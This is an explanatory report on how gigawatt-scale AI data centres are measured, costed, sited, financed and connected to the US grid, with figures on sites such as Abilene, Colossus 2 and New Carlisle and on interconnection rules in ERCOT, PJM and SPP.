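# Siting and financing gigawatt-scale AI data centres

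## What a gigawatt data centre is, what it costs and who builds it

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of chips that train and run AI models, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest now draw more than one gigawatt (GW) of electricity each, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company filings. In late November 2026 it counted 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

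Several companies usually share the work of building such a campus, and each measures its capacity differently. The same site may correctly be described as a 0.8 GW data centre in one account and a 1.2 GW data centre in another, so the units need to be defined first.

### Units of size

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). Energy is power multiplied by time. A site that drew 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours, close to the annual consumption of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

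Data centres typically run at 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. In a cost model of a typical American site with 1 GW of computers, Epoch AI assumes 71% utilisation, 14% on top for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average draw is then 1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14, or 0.81 GW, and electricity costs about $590 million a year. That is some 7% of the roughly $8.5 billion a year it costs to own and run the whole site, but developers compete hard for power because the site can't earn revenue without it.

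IT power is the power available to the computers themselves; leases often call it critical IT load. Facility power adds cooling, power conversion and lighting. The ratio between the two at full load is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default ratio of peak facility power to IT power of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and 1.4 for everyone else. The yearly average is lower than the peak because cooling works hardest on hot days; Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, each of the eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power and needs about 147 MW of facility power. The campus can therefore be described as 0.8 GW, counting its 824 MW of IT power, or 1.2 GW, counting its roughly 1,176 MW of facility power.

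Companies sometimes use an even narrower figure, the power of the AI servers alone. SpaceX, whose AI division SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, wrote in its stock-market filing that the first 110,000 chips there had about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* converts this to 239 MW of IT power by adding about 14% for network and other equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.4, running all of this would take about 335 MW from the grid or a power plant.

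A site's computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would match its peak performance. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and Abilene's chips together about 2.02 × 10²¹, so Abilene has roughly 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The leading data centres had about 100,000 in mid-2024.

Power has nonetheless become the usual measure of size. It limits how many chips a site can run, which is the site's IT power divided by the draw of one chip and its share of the server and network around it. An owner may replace the chips several times, changing the site's count in H100-equivalents each time, while the substation and cooling plant stay in place. Outsiders can also estimate power from cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. But power doesn't capture improvements in the chips. According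 to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, since mid-2024 the record for a single site has doubled every ten months in IT power but every seven months in computing capacity.

### What "a one-gigawatt project" can mean

A company's one-gigawatt project may be at any of five stages. An announced gigawatt is a plan. A requested gigawatt is an application to a utility for a connection, and applying usually costs far less than the connection itself. A contracted gigawatt means that a utility has agreed to supply the power or a landlord has agreed to provide the building. Energised capacity is power the site can draw today. Only the last stage, a gigawatt of installed and working chips, can train a model.

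In Texas, only a small share of the power requested for data centres and other heavy users is in use. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, publishes a running count of these "large loads". Its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) distinguishes between projects with approved planning studies, projects with approval to energise, and projects it has observed drawing power. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the count for April 2026. Applicants had asked for 445.8 GW through 2033. ERCOT had received no studies for 321 GW of that and was reviewing another 93.7 GW, while 22 GW had met its planning requirements. A further 3.2 GW had approval to energise but was not yet operating, and 5.9 GW was energised, about one gigawatt in every 75 requested. The 5.9 GW figure is itself on the high side, because ERCOT adds up the highest draw each site has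 ever reached, whether or not the peaks fell at the same time.

An approved interconnection request does not guarantee a date for receiving power. The grid operator ERCOT explains in its *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) why a customer may get its power late, or only part of it.

Press coverage often treats the stages of a project as one. In November 2025 DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as fully operational, with a cost of $11 billion and an eventual draw of 2.2 GW. Seven of 30 planned buildings were running then. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts those seven at 398 MW of IT power, or about 480 MW of facility power at the hyperscaler ratio, and their cost at $15.1 billion including chips. Amazon therefore had a little over a fifth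 of the 2.2 GW and had probably spent more than $11 billion, though a reader could take the article to mean that it had 2.2 GW for $11 billion.

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* cited satellite images that showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI recorded 239 MW of IT power in operation that month and 946 MW by mid-June. The site therefore reached a gigawatt about five months after the announcement, and only when counting total facility power rather than IT power alone.

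Data centre companies routinely have less capacity running than they have planned or contracted. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* dates the start of operations at its Fairwater Atlanta site to October 2025, when about half of the site's present capacity was running. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer company that rents out AI computing), had about 3.7 GW of contracted power and 1.5 GW of active power in mid-2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion*. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026 and was on course for more than 9 GW by 2029.

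A site can have electricity before its chips are working. In late July 2026 the substation at Abilene looked complete and all eight buildings had roofs, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only four as operational at that date, with a combined 412 MW of IT power.

### What a gigawatt costs

In late 2026, Epoch AI's model puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Computing equipment, meaning servers and the network that joins them, accounts for $26 billion. The other $12 billion is construction, which covers the buildings, electrical and cooling plant, land and utility works. For Abilene's 0.824 gigawatts of IT power, the model gives a cost of about $31 billion.

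A gigawatt of facility power costs less than a gigawatt of IT power because part of it never reaches a server. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 1 GW of facility power supports 0.83 GW of IT power and costs $38 billion ÷ 1.2, or $31.7 billion. With a peak PUE of 1.4, it supports 0.71 GW and costs $27.1 billion. This range is the basis for the round figure of $30 billion. The site with the higher PUE costs less per gigawatt of facility power only because it holds fewer computers.

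The choice of unit also explains other disagreements. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Dividing by 1.14 to account for the 14% overhead for other IT equipment gives $38.6 billion, in line with the present figure. The same data centre can therefore be quoted at $44 billion, $38 billion or $30 billion per gigawatt, depending on which costs and which power are counted.

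Some estimates differ in substance. The investment firm Bernstein estimated a cost of about $35 billion, with 39% going to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the AI computation, according to Briefly's *Why Nvidia is worth $5 trillion*. Mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third, and *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts generators and turbines at about 6% of the total. Epoch AI's model of yearly costs assumes that the grid supplies all the power, so a campus that builds its own power plant will cost more than the model estimates.

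The newest chips raise the cost. Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of Nvidia's servers, estimated that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The estimate assumes 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else. In Epoch AI's model, all the computing equipment costs $26 billion. Nvidia's own estimate is higher. In its keynote at the 2026 GTC Taipei conference, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*, the company said that a gigawatt had once cost $20 to 30 billion, now cost $50 to 60 billion and would soon cost $80 to 100 billion.

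These claims are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's method, which applies one cost per watt to every site on the grounds that the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time. Timing partly explains the difference. Epoch AI's $38 billion fits the sites now running, which mostly hold Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation before Vera Rubin) or Amazon's and Google's own chips, while Foxconn's figure is for campuses still to be equipped. Nvidia's figure is a round number from a company that sells the equipment and was arguing that such an expensive plant must work the first time. For a campus that will open with Vera Rubin chips, a figure near Foxconn's estimate is the safer assumption. That is about a quarter above Epoch AI's figure if the gigawatt refers to IT power.

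Announced costs also depend on whose budget they come from. The company that puts up the building may count only construction, and the company that installs the chips may count only equipment, in which case neither figure is the full cost of the data centre.

### The largest sites in late November 2026

By Epoch AI's estimates, five sites led the world at the end of November 2026.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users |
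|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Fayetteville, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (both likely) |

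Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have a gigawatt of IT power, though Abilene also reaches a gigawatt when measured by facility power. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing capacity, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips provide about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 for the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

The ranking is uncertain. Only days earlier, Epoch AI had ranked New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That margin is wider than the gap between any two neighbours in the table. Epoch AI also inferred some of the latest additions from the pace of earlier work. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings at Abilene, and Epoch AI marked them as running on 1 November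 because earlier buildings had taken about seven months from a similar stage.

These sites will not lead for long. The same ranking projects 2,263 MW of IT power for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028 and 1,925 MW for New Carlisle once its remaining buildings open.

### Who takes part, and in what order

The table's two right-hand columns seldom match, and they leave out the company that put up the building. At Abilene, the AI developer (the company that trains the models) is OpenAI. It uses chips owned by Oracle, a hyperscaler, in buildings by Crusoe, a site developer. A site developer secures land, power and permits, then builds a data centre to rent out or sell. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the site developer there is QTS, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably uses much of the computing. At Prometheus, Meta fills all these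 roles itself, though other companies supply the power and the chips. SpaceXAI does much the same at Colossus 2, but also rents computing to its competitor Anthropic and to Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

A neocloud such as CoreWeave or Fluidstack plays the same role as Oracle at Abilene, as an intermediary between the building and the AI developer. Unlike Oracle, it has no large older business to support it, so it depends more heavily on outside funding. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reported that yields on some CoreWeave bonds had recently passed 16%, and that its chief executive expected most of the capital for 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

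The utility delivers electricity to the site under the grid operator's oversight. Lenders, including banks, bond investors and private credit funds, provide much of the money and expect to be repaid from the tenant's payments. If they doubt the tenant can pay, a financially stronger company may guarantee its payments. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments to SB Energy, the developer of a planned OpenAI campus in Ohio with 8 GW of IT power and 10 GW of new generation. Nvidia will also be the site's only chip supplier.

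From bare land to running chips, the usual order of work is this:

1. A site developer, hyperscaler or AI developer finds land with power in reach and buys it, leases it or takes an option on it.
2. It applies to the utility for a connection, and the utility and the grid operator study what the new load would do to the grid.
3. The two sides sign an agreement on how much power the site will get, from what date and at what price.
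4. Local and state authorities rule on zoning, construction and air pollution, the last because even a grid-powered site keeps backup generators.
5. If the builder does not mean to use the site itself, it signs a tenant.
6. Lenders and investors commit the money for construction, largely on the strength of the tenant's lease.
7. Contractors clear the land, put up the buildings and install the substation and cooling plant.
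8. The utility energises the site, or the owner starts up a power plant of its own.
9. The owner of the chips installs and tests them, one building at a time, and the user's work begins.

In practice the steps overlap. Oracle began delivering server racks to the first building at Abilene in June 2025, months before the campus's 1 GW substation was finished, because a 200 MW substation from 2022 was enough for the first two buildings. Elon Musk's xAI avoided much of the wait. In 2024 it took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis and filled it with 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. For Colossus 2, it put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there.

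## How a site is chosen

Developers choosing a site for an AI campus start with electricity. A site is usable if the developer can show credible evidence of how much power it will get and when. The amount matters because power usually arrives in stages. The Abilene site, for instance, was usable for two buildings well before it was usable for eight.

Well-placed land does not come with a claim on power, and even an announced campus may have no evidence to support its claim. For a site that will draw from the grid, the first evidence is a "will-serve" letter, in which the utility states that it can supply the customer. A completed study, a signed agreement and finally an energised substation are progressively stronger evidence. For a site with its own power plant, the evidence is an air permit, a gas supply, turbines on order and the money to pay for them. The law firm Nixon Peabody advised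 developers in May 2026 to get the utility's letter before committing serious money. This is a minimal requirement, since such a letter rarely guarantees a date.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, describes an oversupply of early-stage projects, which landowners and developers announce based on preliminary power estimates, often with no financing, grid study or equipment order. By its count, large users' requests for power in the US passed 500 GW in December 2025 and have since passed 1,000 GW, about twice the average output of all American power plants. Most of these projects therefore can't open near the dates their backers give.

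Speculation is profitable because a claim on a site costs little. A speculator can take an option on farmland, which is the right to buy or lease it at an agreed price within a set period, and apply to the utility for a connection. If the utility commits to a date, the site is worth far more to a company that needs power soon. Careful buyers use options too. Nixon Peabody recommends completing the purchase or lease in steps as the grid study passes its milestones, so that the developer pays for the land only as the power becomes more certain.

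Larger companies practise land banking, acquiring land and power years before they need them and building in phases. Data Center Frontier's *Land and Expand* gives Applied Digital's Delta Forge and Vantage's Lighthouse as examples of campuses planned this way. Land banking can look like speculation from outside, and the main difference is whether the holder has the means to build.

### What developers look for

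A developer can buy land, fibre and cooling equipment, and can hire labour at a high price. Spending more can get first power sooner only in some places, and it can't reliably secure capacity on a full transmission line, rights to scarce water or the consent of neighbours.

How soon a site can get power usually matters most. In Epoch AI's model, electricity is only about 7% of a site's yearly cost, so a developer could pay double for it and raise the total by only about 7%. Opening a year late would lose the owner a year's revenue, which must exceed the entire yearly cost for the site to make a profit.

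Nixon Peabody puts the wait for a grid connection at five to seven years in crowded regions. A developer can shorten that wait by building a power plant or buying a site from someone who has already done the early work. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amazon had acquired GW Ranch in Pecos County, West Texas, which came with plans for a gas plant of up to 7.65 GW. Texas had issued the plant's air permit in January 2026. The campus will start without a grid connection and is designed to connect later.

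Transmission lines and gas pipelines come next, because they determine how much power can reach the site and how soon. A developer can pay for a short link to either if the neighbouring owners grant easements (rights to cross their land). Epoch AI attributes the concentration of planned campuses in Texas, the rest of the South and the Midwest to abundant gas and lighter regulation. Nixon Peabody adds that Ohio, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska are absorbing projects displaced from Virginia, New York and New Jersey.

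A site also needs room to expand. Abilene covers 875 acres for about 1.2 GW of facility power, or some 730 acres per gigawatt. Even at $50,000 an acre, that land would cost $44 million, about 0.1% of the cost of the finished campus. The difficulty is buying enough adjoining land before the owners learn who the buyer is. Steep slopes and federal ownership can also rule land out.

Fibre, the optical cable that carries data, is easier to add, since a developer can pay to lay a new line to a remote site. Orrick's *Megawatts to Megabytes* (2025), a law firm's guide for developers, describes siting as a trade-off between being close to customers and networks and having a firm power supply. For AI campuses, power matters much more than closeness.

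How much water a site needs depends on its cooling system. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water. An air-cooled chiller blows air over refrigerated coils and can reuse much more of its water, but it usually uses more electricity. A developer in a dry area can therefore choose air-cooled chillers. US data centres directly used about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, which is small next to the roughly 36.5 trillion used by agriculture, but local limits can still stop a project. In Fort Meade, Florida, a project with local approval stopped because of constraints on its water permit, according to Nixon Peabody.

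The local supply of labour affects the cost of building at a site more than whether it can be done. About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025, and in a thinly populated county the contractor has to bring in and house a workforce of that size.

Tax breaks can decide the choice between two sites that would get power at about the same time, but legislatures can withdraw them, and Nixon Peabody advises developers to calculate the finances of Virginia projects with and without the state's exemption. The firm also argues that local acceptance now matters as much as power, which would move it from the last criterion to one of the first. A law firm has an interest in stressing legal and political risk, but by that May lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to halt data centre construction, and a developer can't overcome a ban by spending more on the site.

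### Why distance to users matters little

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 km per second. Texas and New York are around 2,500 km apart, so the journey takes:

2,500 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.0125 seconds, or 12.5 milliseconds

Epoch AI compares the network delay with the time a language model needs to write its answer. At 100 words per second, a 1,000-word answer takes 10 seconds, 800 times as long as the delay. Between Texas and Tokyo, about 10,000 km apart, the delay rises to 50 milliseconds. A data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds.

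Even under less favourable assumptions, the network delay is small compared with the time the model takes to write its answer. Counting the user's request as well as the reply doubles the delay to 25 milliseconds, and real cables add more because they don't run in straight lines. But if the model wrote ten times as fast, the answer would still take a second, 40 times as long as the round trip. An AI agent that exchanged messages with a distant computer 100 times in a row would add 2.5 seconds to a task that probably takes minutes.

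Distance matters when a machine has to react at once, as in Epoch AI's examples of autonomous vehicles and AI-driven video games. A car at motorway speed, about 30 metres per second, travels 75 centimetres during a signal's 25-millisecond round trip. A game that draws 60 frames a second has under 17 milliseconds for each frame, so a reply from Texas would reach a player in New York at least a frame late. Operators of such services need computing near their users, or in the car or console itself. No user is waiting for an answer during training, so a developer can train a model wherever there is power.

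### One large campus or several

A developer that needs 5 GW can build one 5 GW campus or five 1 GW campuses. One campus may be cheaper per gigawatt, partly because the developer needs approval in only one place. Splitting the project across several campuses lets the developer use smaller amounts of spare power. A utility with 300 MW to spare can't supply a gigawatt campus, but five such utilities could together supply 1.5 GW, possibly years sooner than any one of them could alone.

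Answering users' requests is easy to split among sites because each request needs only a small group of chips. Training is harder to split because, in the usual method, many chips process different portions of the data at the same time, then combine their results to update a single model before the next step. Short cables carry this traffic within a campus, but sending it between campuses requires costly long-distance links and makes each exchange slower. A network across sites also has more points at which a fault can interrupt the training run.

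Training across sites does let a developer use spare power wherever it exists, and it would become necessary if the largest training runs outgrew the largest campus. In a guide published with its data centre database in late 2025, Epoch AI judged this unlikely for the next two years. It started from Grok 4, which xAI trained on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, and assumed that the computing used for frontier training would keep growing fivefold a year. Two years of growth gives 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about half of what Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to have.

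One year into the forecast, the same trend gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and each of the five largest sites in late November 2026 had at least 769,000. A single campus is therefore large enough for a training run of that size, though its owner may want many of the chips for serving users. Developers may also spread training across sites for convenience. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network so they can work on the same job. Epoch AI's best guess was that training at one site would remain the norm, but it called this far from clear.

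### Why few countries can host many gigawatts

Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the US to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. To show what such demand would mean elsewhere, it compared both 30 GW and 3.3 GW, its estimate for the full Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with the electricity several countries generate.

| Country | 30 GW as a share of national power | 3.3 GW as a share of national power |
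|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| United States | 5% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 25% | 2.5% |
| France | 50% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 9% |

Epoch AI based these shares on the electricity that each country generated in 2024, although people often describe them as shares of generating capacity. Average output is lower than capacity because no country runs all its power plants at full output all the time. The 90% for the United Kingdom implies an average output of about 33 GW. The American figure is rounded down, since 30 GW would be 6% of the roughly 500 GW that Epoch AI uses elsewhere for the US.

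The comparison slightly overstates the burden, because data centres don't draw their full capacity all the time. At the usual 60 to 80% of capacity, 30 GW of data centres would draw 18 to 24 GW on average, so Britain would have to generate 54 to 72% more electricity. It would also need enough power plants and lines to supply the full 30 GW when the data centres ran at full power.

A smaller country can host one or two gigawatt campuses, as the last column shows, and some governments want computing on their own soil for independence. But 3.3 GW arriving in one region would strain the local grid even where the national share looks modest. New power plants can raise the limit over time, but for the next few years China and the US are the only countries in the table that could add tens of gigawatts without transforming their electricity supply.

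### Three hard cases

A bitcoin mine is a warehouse of computers that earn the digital currency by performing calculations. If it has a live grid connection, its land already meets the definition for the amount of power in its contract, provided the utility lets a new user take over the contract. Some miners agree in their contracts to switch off when the grid is short of power, which an AI developer may not accept.

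At a bitcoin mine, the buildings are worth much less than the grid connection. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws over 100 kW and needs liquid cooling, while racks in ordinary data centres commonly draw about 10 kW and can be cooled with fans and air conditioning. The owner will therefore usually have to rebuild before AI chips can use the power. Mining companies have still signed large AI contracts. The Machine Behind AI's *Chapter 18*, an unsigned online guide, puts the total at about $59 billion, including $10.2 billion between Core Scientific and CoreWeave and $9.7 billion between IREN and Microsoft. The total is rough, but contracts of this size suggest that tenants will pay a lot for power that is already connected.

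The first Colossus, in the former Electrolux factory in Memphis, is a less clear case. The factory gave xAI a finished shell, which saved months of construction. But an H100 chip with its share of the server and network draws about 1.4 kW, so 100,000 of them need about 140 MW of IT power, far more than an appliance factory normally uses. The building alone was therefore not enough. Epoch AI notes that xAI was told to expect the work to take two years, and that the company may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. The turbines and xAI's willingness to take a legal risk probably explain part of the speed.

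Fermi America's campus in Carson County, Texas, shows how far an announcement can be from a usable site. The company, which former Texas governor Rick Perry co-founded, announced Project Matador in June 2025 as an 11 GW campus with its own gas and nuclear plants, on land leased from Texas Tech University for 99 years. AJ Bell's *Fermi kicks off Matador build with 'strong' third-quarter foundation* reported that Fermi had raised $785 million by selling shares and that the company said it was on track to have 1 GW online by the end of 2026.

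In December 2025 a prospective tenant ended an agreement to advance Fermi up to $150 million for construction but was still pursuing a lease, according to Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant*. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data centre projects, records that construction paused in February 2026, the month Texas granted the air permit.

According to Converge Digest's summary of its 2025 annual report, Fermi had no revenue that year. It raised $1.01 billion and spent about $600 million on investment and operations, which left roughly $400 million, but it expected to need about $2 billion for construction over the following 12 months. It also replaced its goal of 1.1 GW by the end of 2026 with one of about 2 GW by the end of 2027. Its initial grid supply was to be 200 MW, with the first 86 MW due in the second half of 2026. Cleanview dates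 the 86 MW to January 2026, but the company's account is probably more reliable, and January may be when the contract began.

In May 2026 Fermi described construction as "progressing on schedule", which must refer to the revised schedule. Bloomberg Government's *Fermi Plans to Hire New CEO and Secure Tenant Within 90 Days* (2026) reported that the company had also raised its planned capacity to as much as 17 GW and promised a binding tenant by mid-August. The lease has caused trouble too. Goldenstein's *Texas Tech chair pushed Fermi data center for lucrative deals* (2026) reported in November on records of an attempt by Cody Campbell, who chairs the university's board, to obtain a controlling role and a contract for his oil and gas company from Fermi's former chief executive.

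Under Fermi's revised schedule, the campus will not have the promised gigawatt by the end of 2026. Fermi controls more than 5,000 acres and has an air permit, some bought or leased turbines, and an 86 MW grid supply that should grow to 200 MW. On the evidence so far, Matador is a usable site for at most 200 MW, and the other 10.8 GW of the original plan has only been announced.

Like Fermi's campus, Amazon's GW Ranch has a Texas air permit and a plan to generate gigawatts from gas. But Amazon can pay for the turbines itself and has its own use for the computing, while Fermi needs a tenant before lenders are likely to fund a plant of that size. A tenant or a rich owner is therefore part of the evidence that a campus planning to generate its own power will do so.

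## Connecting a gigawatt to the grid

Interconnection is the process of connecting a large user or a power plant to the grid, including the studies, agreements and construction. For a gigawatt campus it usually takes years, mainly because the grid around a site rarely has a gigawatt of spare capacity.

### From request to energisation

The developer first sends the utility that owns the local transmission lines a request stating the site's location, its peak draw and the date it wants each stage of power. In the region run by PJM, which covers 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, the next step depends on who will buy the transmission service. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), a utility that will serve the campus as its own retail customer studies the request in its local planning, and PJM checks only that the resulting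 works do not harm the wider grid. A customer entitled to request transmission service directly from PJM joins its New Services Queue alongside new power plants. PJM studies the queued requests in batches over three rounds, and applicants decide after each round whether to continue.

SPP, the grid operator for much of the central US, charges large users a non-refundable $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit to pay for the connection study, plus $200,000 if the project needs a simulation of very fast electrical disturbances. The local transmission owner may ask for another $25,000. Together these charges come to $335,000, less than 0.001% of the $38 billion that a gigawatt of IT power costs. FERC approved them partly because it expected them to discourage speculation, but charges this small will probably deter only the least serious applicants.

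The engineers then model the grid with the new load on it. They look for lines and transformers that would overheat, places where the voltage would drop too far, and faults that could spread if the campus or a nearby line suddenly disconnected. PJM's version of the study estimates how much spare capacity the grid has, the cost of adding more, and when the site could connect.

If the grid lacks spare capacity, the utility has to build network upgrades, such as new lines, larger transformers or a substation. Buckeye, an electricity cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's part of the PJM grid, mostly from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment. Utilities, developers and regulators disagree about who should pay for these upgrades.

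The agreement that follows sets the amount of power, the dates, the payments and the rules for operating the site. SPP's rules require large users to send it live data on their consumption and let the transmission operator disconnect them remotely. Their power use may not rise or fall by more than 20 MW a minute unless SPP directs otherwise, so a 1 GW campus needs at least 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

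The last step is energisation, when the utility tests the new equipment and switches on the supply, often in stages as it finishes each part of the upgrades.

### Why it takes years

Nixon Peabody's estimate of five to seven years in crowded regions fits what utilities and grid operators have said. Dominion, which serves the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that new sites above 100 MW there could wait up to seven years to connect. SPP lets customers use a temporary service for as long as seven years while they arrange permanent supply.

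Studies account for only part of the wait. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) puts PJM's study process at two years, which would leave three to five years for building. PJM says power plants and transmission lines are not being added fast enough to keep up with data centres. In 2025 it forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. AES Ohio, one of the smaller utilities in PJM, expects 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, nearly enough to triple its peak.

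Speculative requests slow down the real ones because engineers often have to assume that projects earlier in line will go ahead. If a 1 GW project drops out, the next developer's study may call for upgrades that are no longer needed, and the utility has to redo the study. Duplicate requests have the same effect. A developer that wants one campus may apply to four utilities and build wherever it gets the best connection date, and all four plan for the same gigawatt until it chooses.

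PJM tried to reduce this double counting in 2026. It has no queue for large users and relies on utilities to tell it how much demand to expect (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). Utilities must now ask large customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere. For the near-term years of the forecast, PJM looks for a firm commitment, such as a service contract or a commitment to build.

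Utilities then lowered their forecasts. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of generating capacity for data centres, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated it might now need as little as 630 MW. The purchase was meant to cover only the gap between demand and supply, so a modest change in the forecast can remove most of it. The 6.2 GW difference is about 4% of PJM's peak demand. Some of the projects no longer counted may also be real but lack a signed contract.

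### Firm and flexible service

Firm service is power at all hours, except in an emergency. Under non-firm or flexible service, the grid operator may cut the customer's supply when the grid is short of power or a line is full. This usually happens at peak hours, on the hottest afternoons or coldest mornings. Utilities size the grid for those hours, so a campus that can use less power then may be able to connect before grid upgrades are finished.

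FERC has approved several versions. SPP's, which FERC accepted on 5 June 2026, supplies power as available to large users that still lack the power plants or lines for firm service. In PJM, FERC has ordered new services for co-located load, meaning a data centre that connects on a power plant's side of the grid connection. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) lists them:

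- interim service, which the operator can interrupt until it has finished the upgrades needed for full firm service;
- firm contract demand, a fixed amount of firm grid power, which can be less than the site uses because its own plant supplies the rest;
- non-firm contract demand, an agreed amount that the operator can interrupt.

Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that a large data centre taking full firm service would probably have to wait for every necessary upgrade, while the interim service would give it power sooner.

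Consider a campus that draws a constant 1 GW and accepts cuts equal to 0.25% of its yearly energy:

8,760 hours × 0.0025 = 21.9 hours

The campus could meet this by shutting down for about 22 hours a year, or by reducing its draw by a quarter for 88 hours. Either way, it would use 21.9 gigawatt-hours less. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, and 0.25% of that is about $21 million. Opening one year earlier would add as much computing as 400 years of these cuts would remove.

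This calculation leaves out some costs. The 0.25% is an average, so a year with a severe heatwave or cold spell could bring several times as many cuts. An operator that serves users may also face high demand for its models on the afternoons when its power is cut, and may owe customers compensation if the service fails. Even so, an earlier start is worth so much that most developers facing a wait of several years should prefer flexible service, provided the contract caps the cuts.

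### How much new load the grid could take

Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the US grid could serve on these terms in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the bodies that match supply and demand in each area, which together cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed that each authority could always supply as much as it had at its highest summer or winter peak. Then they added the same amount of new load, L, to every hour and counted any excess over the peak as a cut:

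energy cut = sum over all hours of max(0, existing demand + L − seasonal peak)

They raised L until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new load would use running at full power all year.

| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load the grid could take (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
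| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |

These amounts are large because the power system is built for a few extreme hours and on average supplies about half of its peak. The cuts at the 0.25% level are spread over 85 hours instead of 22 because most are partial. On average, the new load would have to give up about a quarter of its power in those hours.

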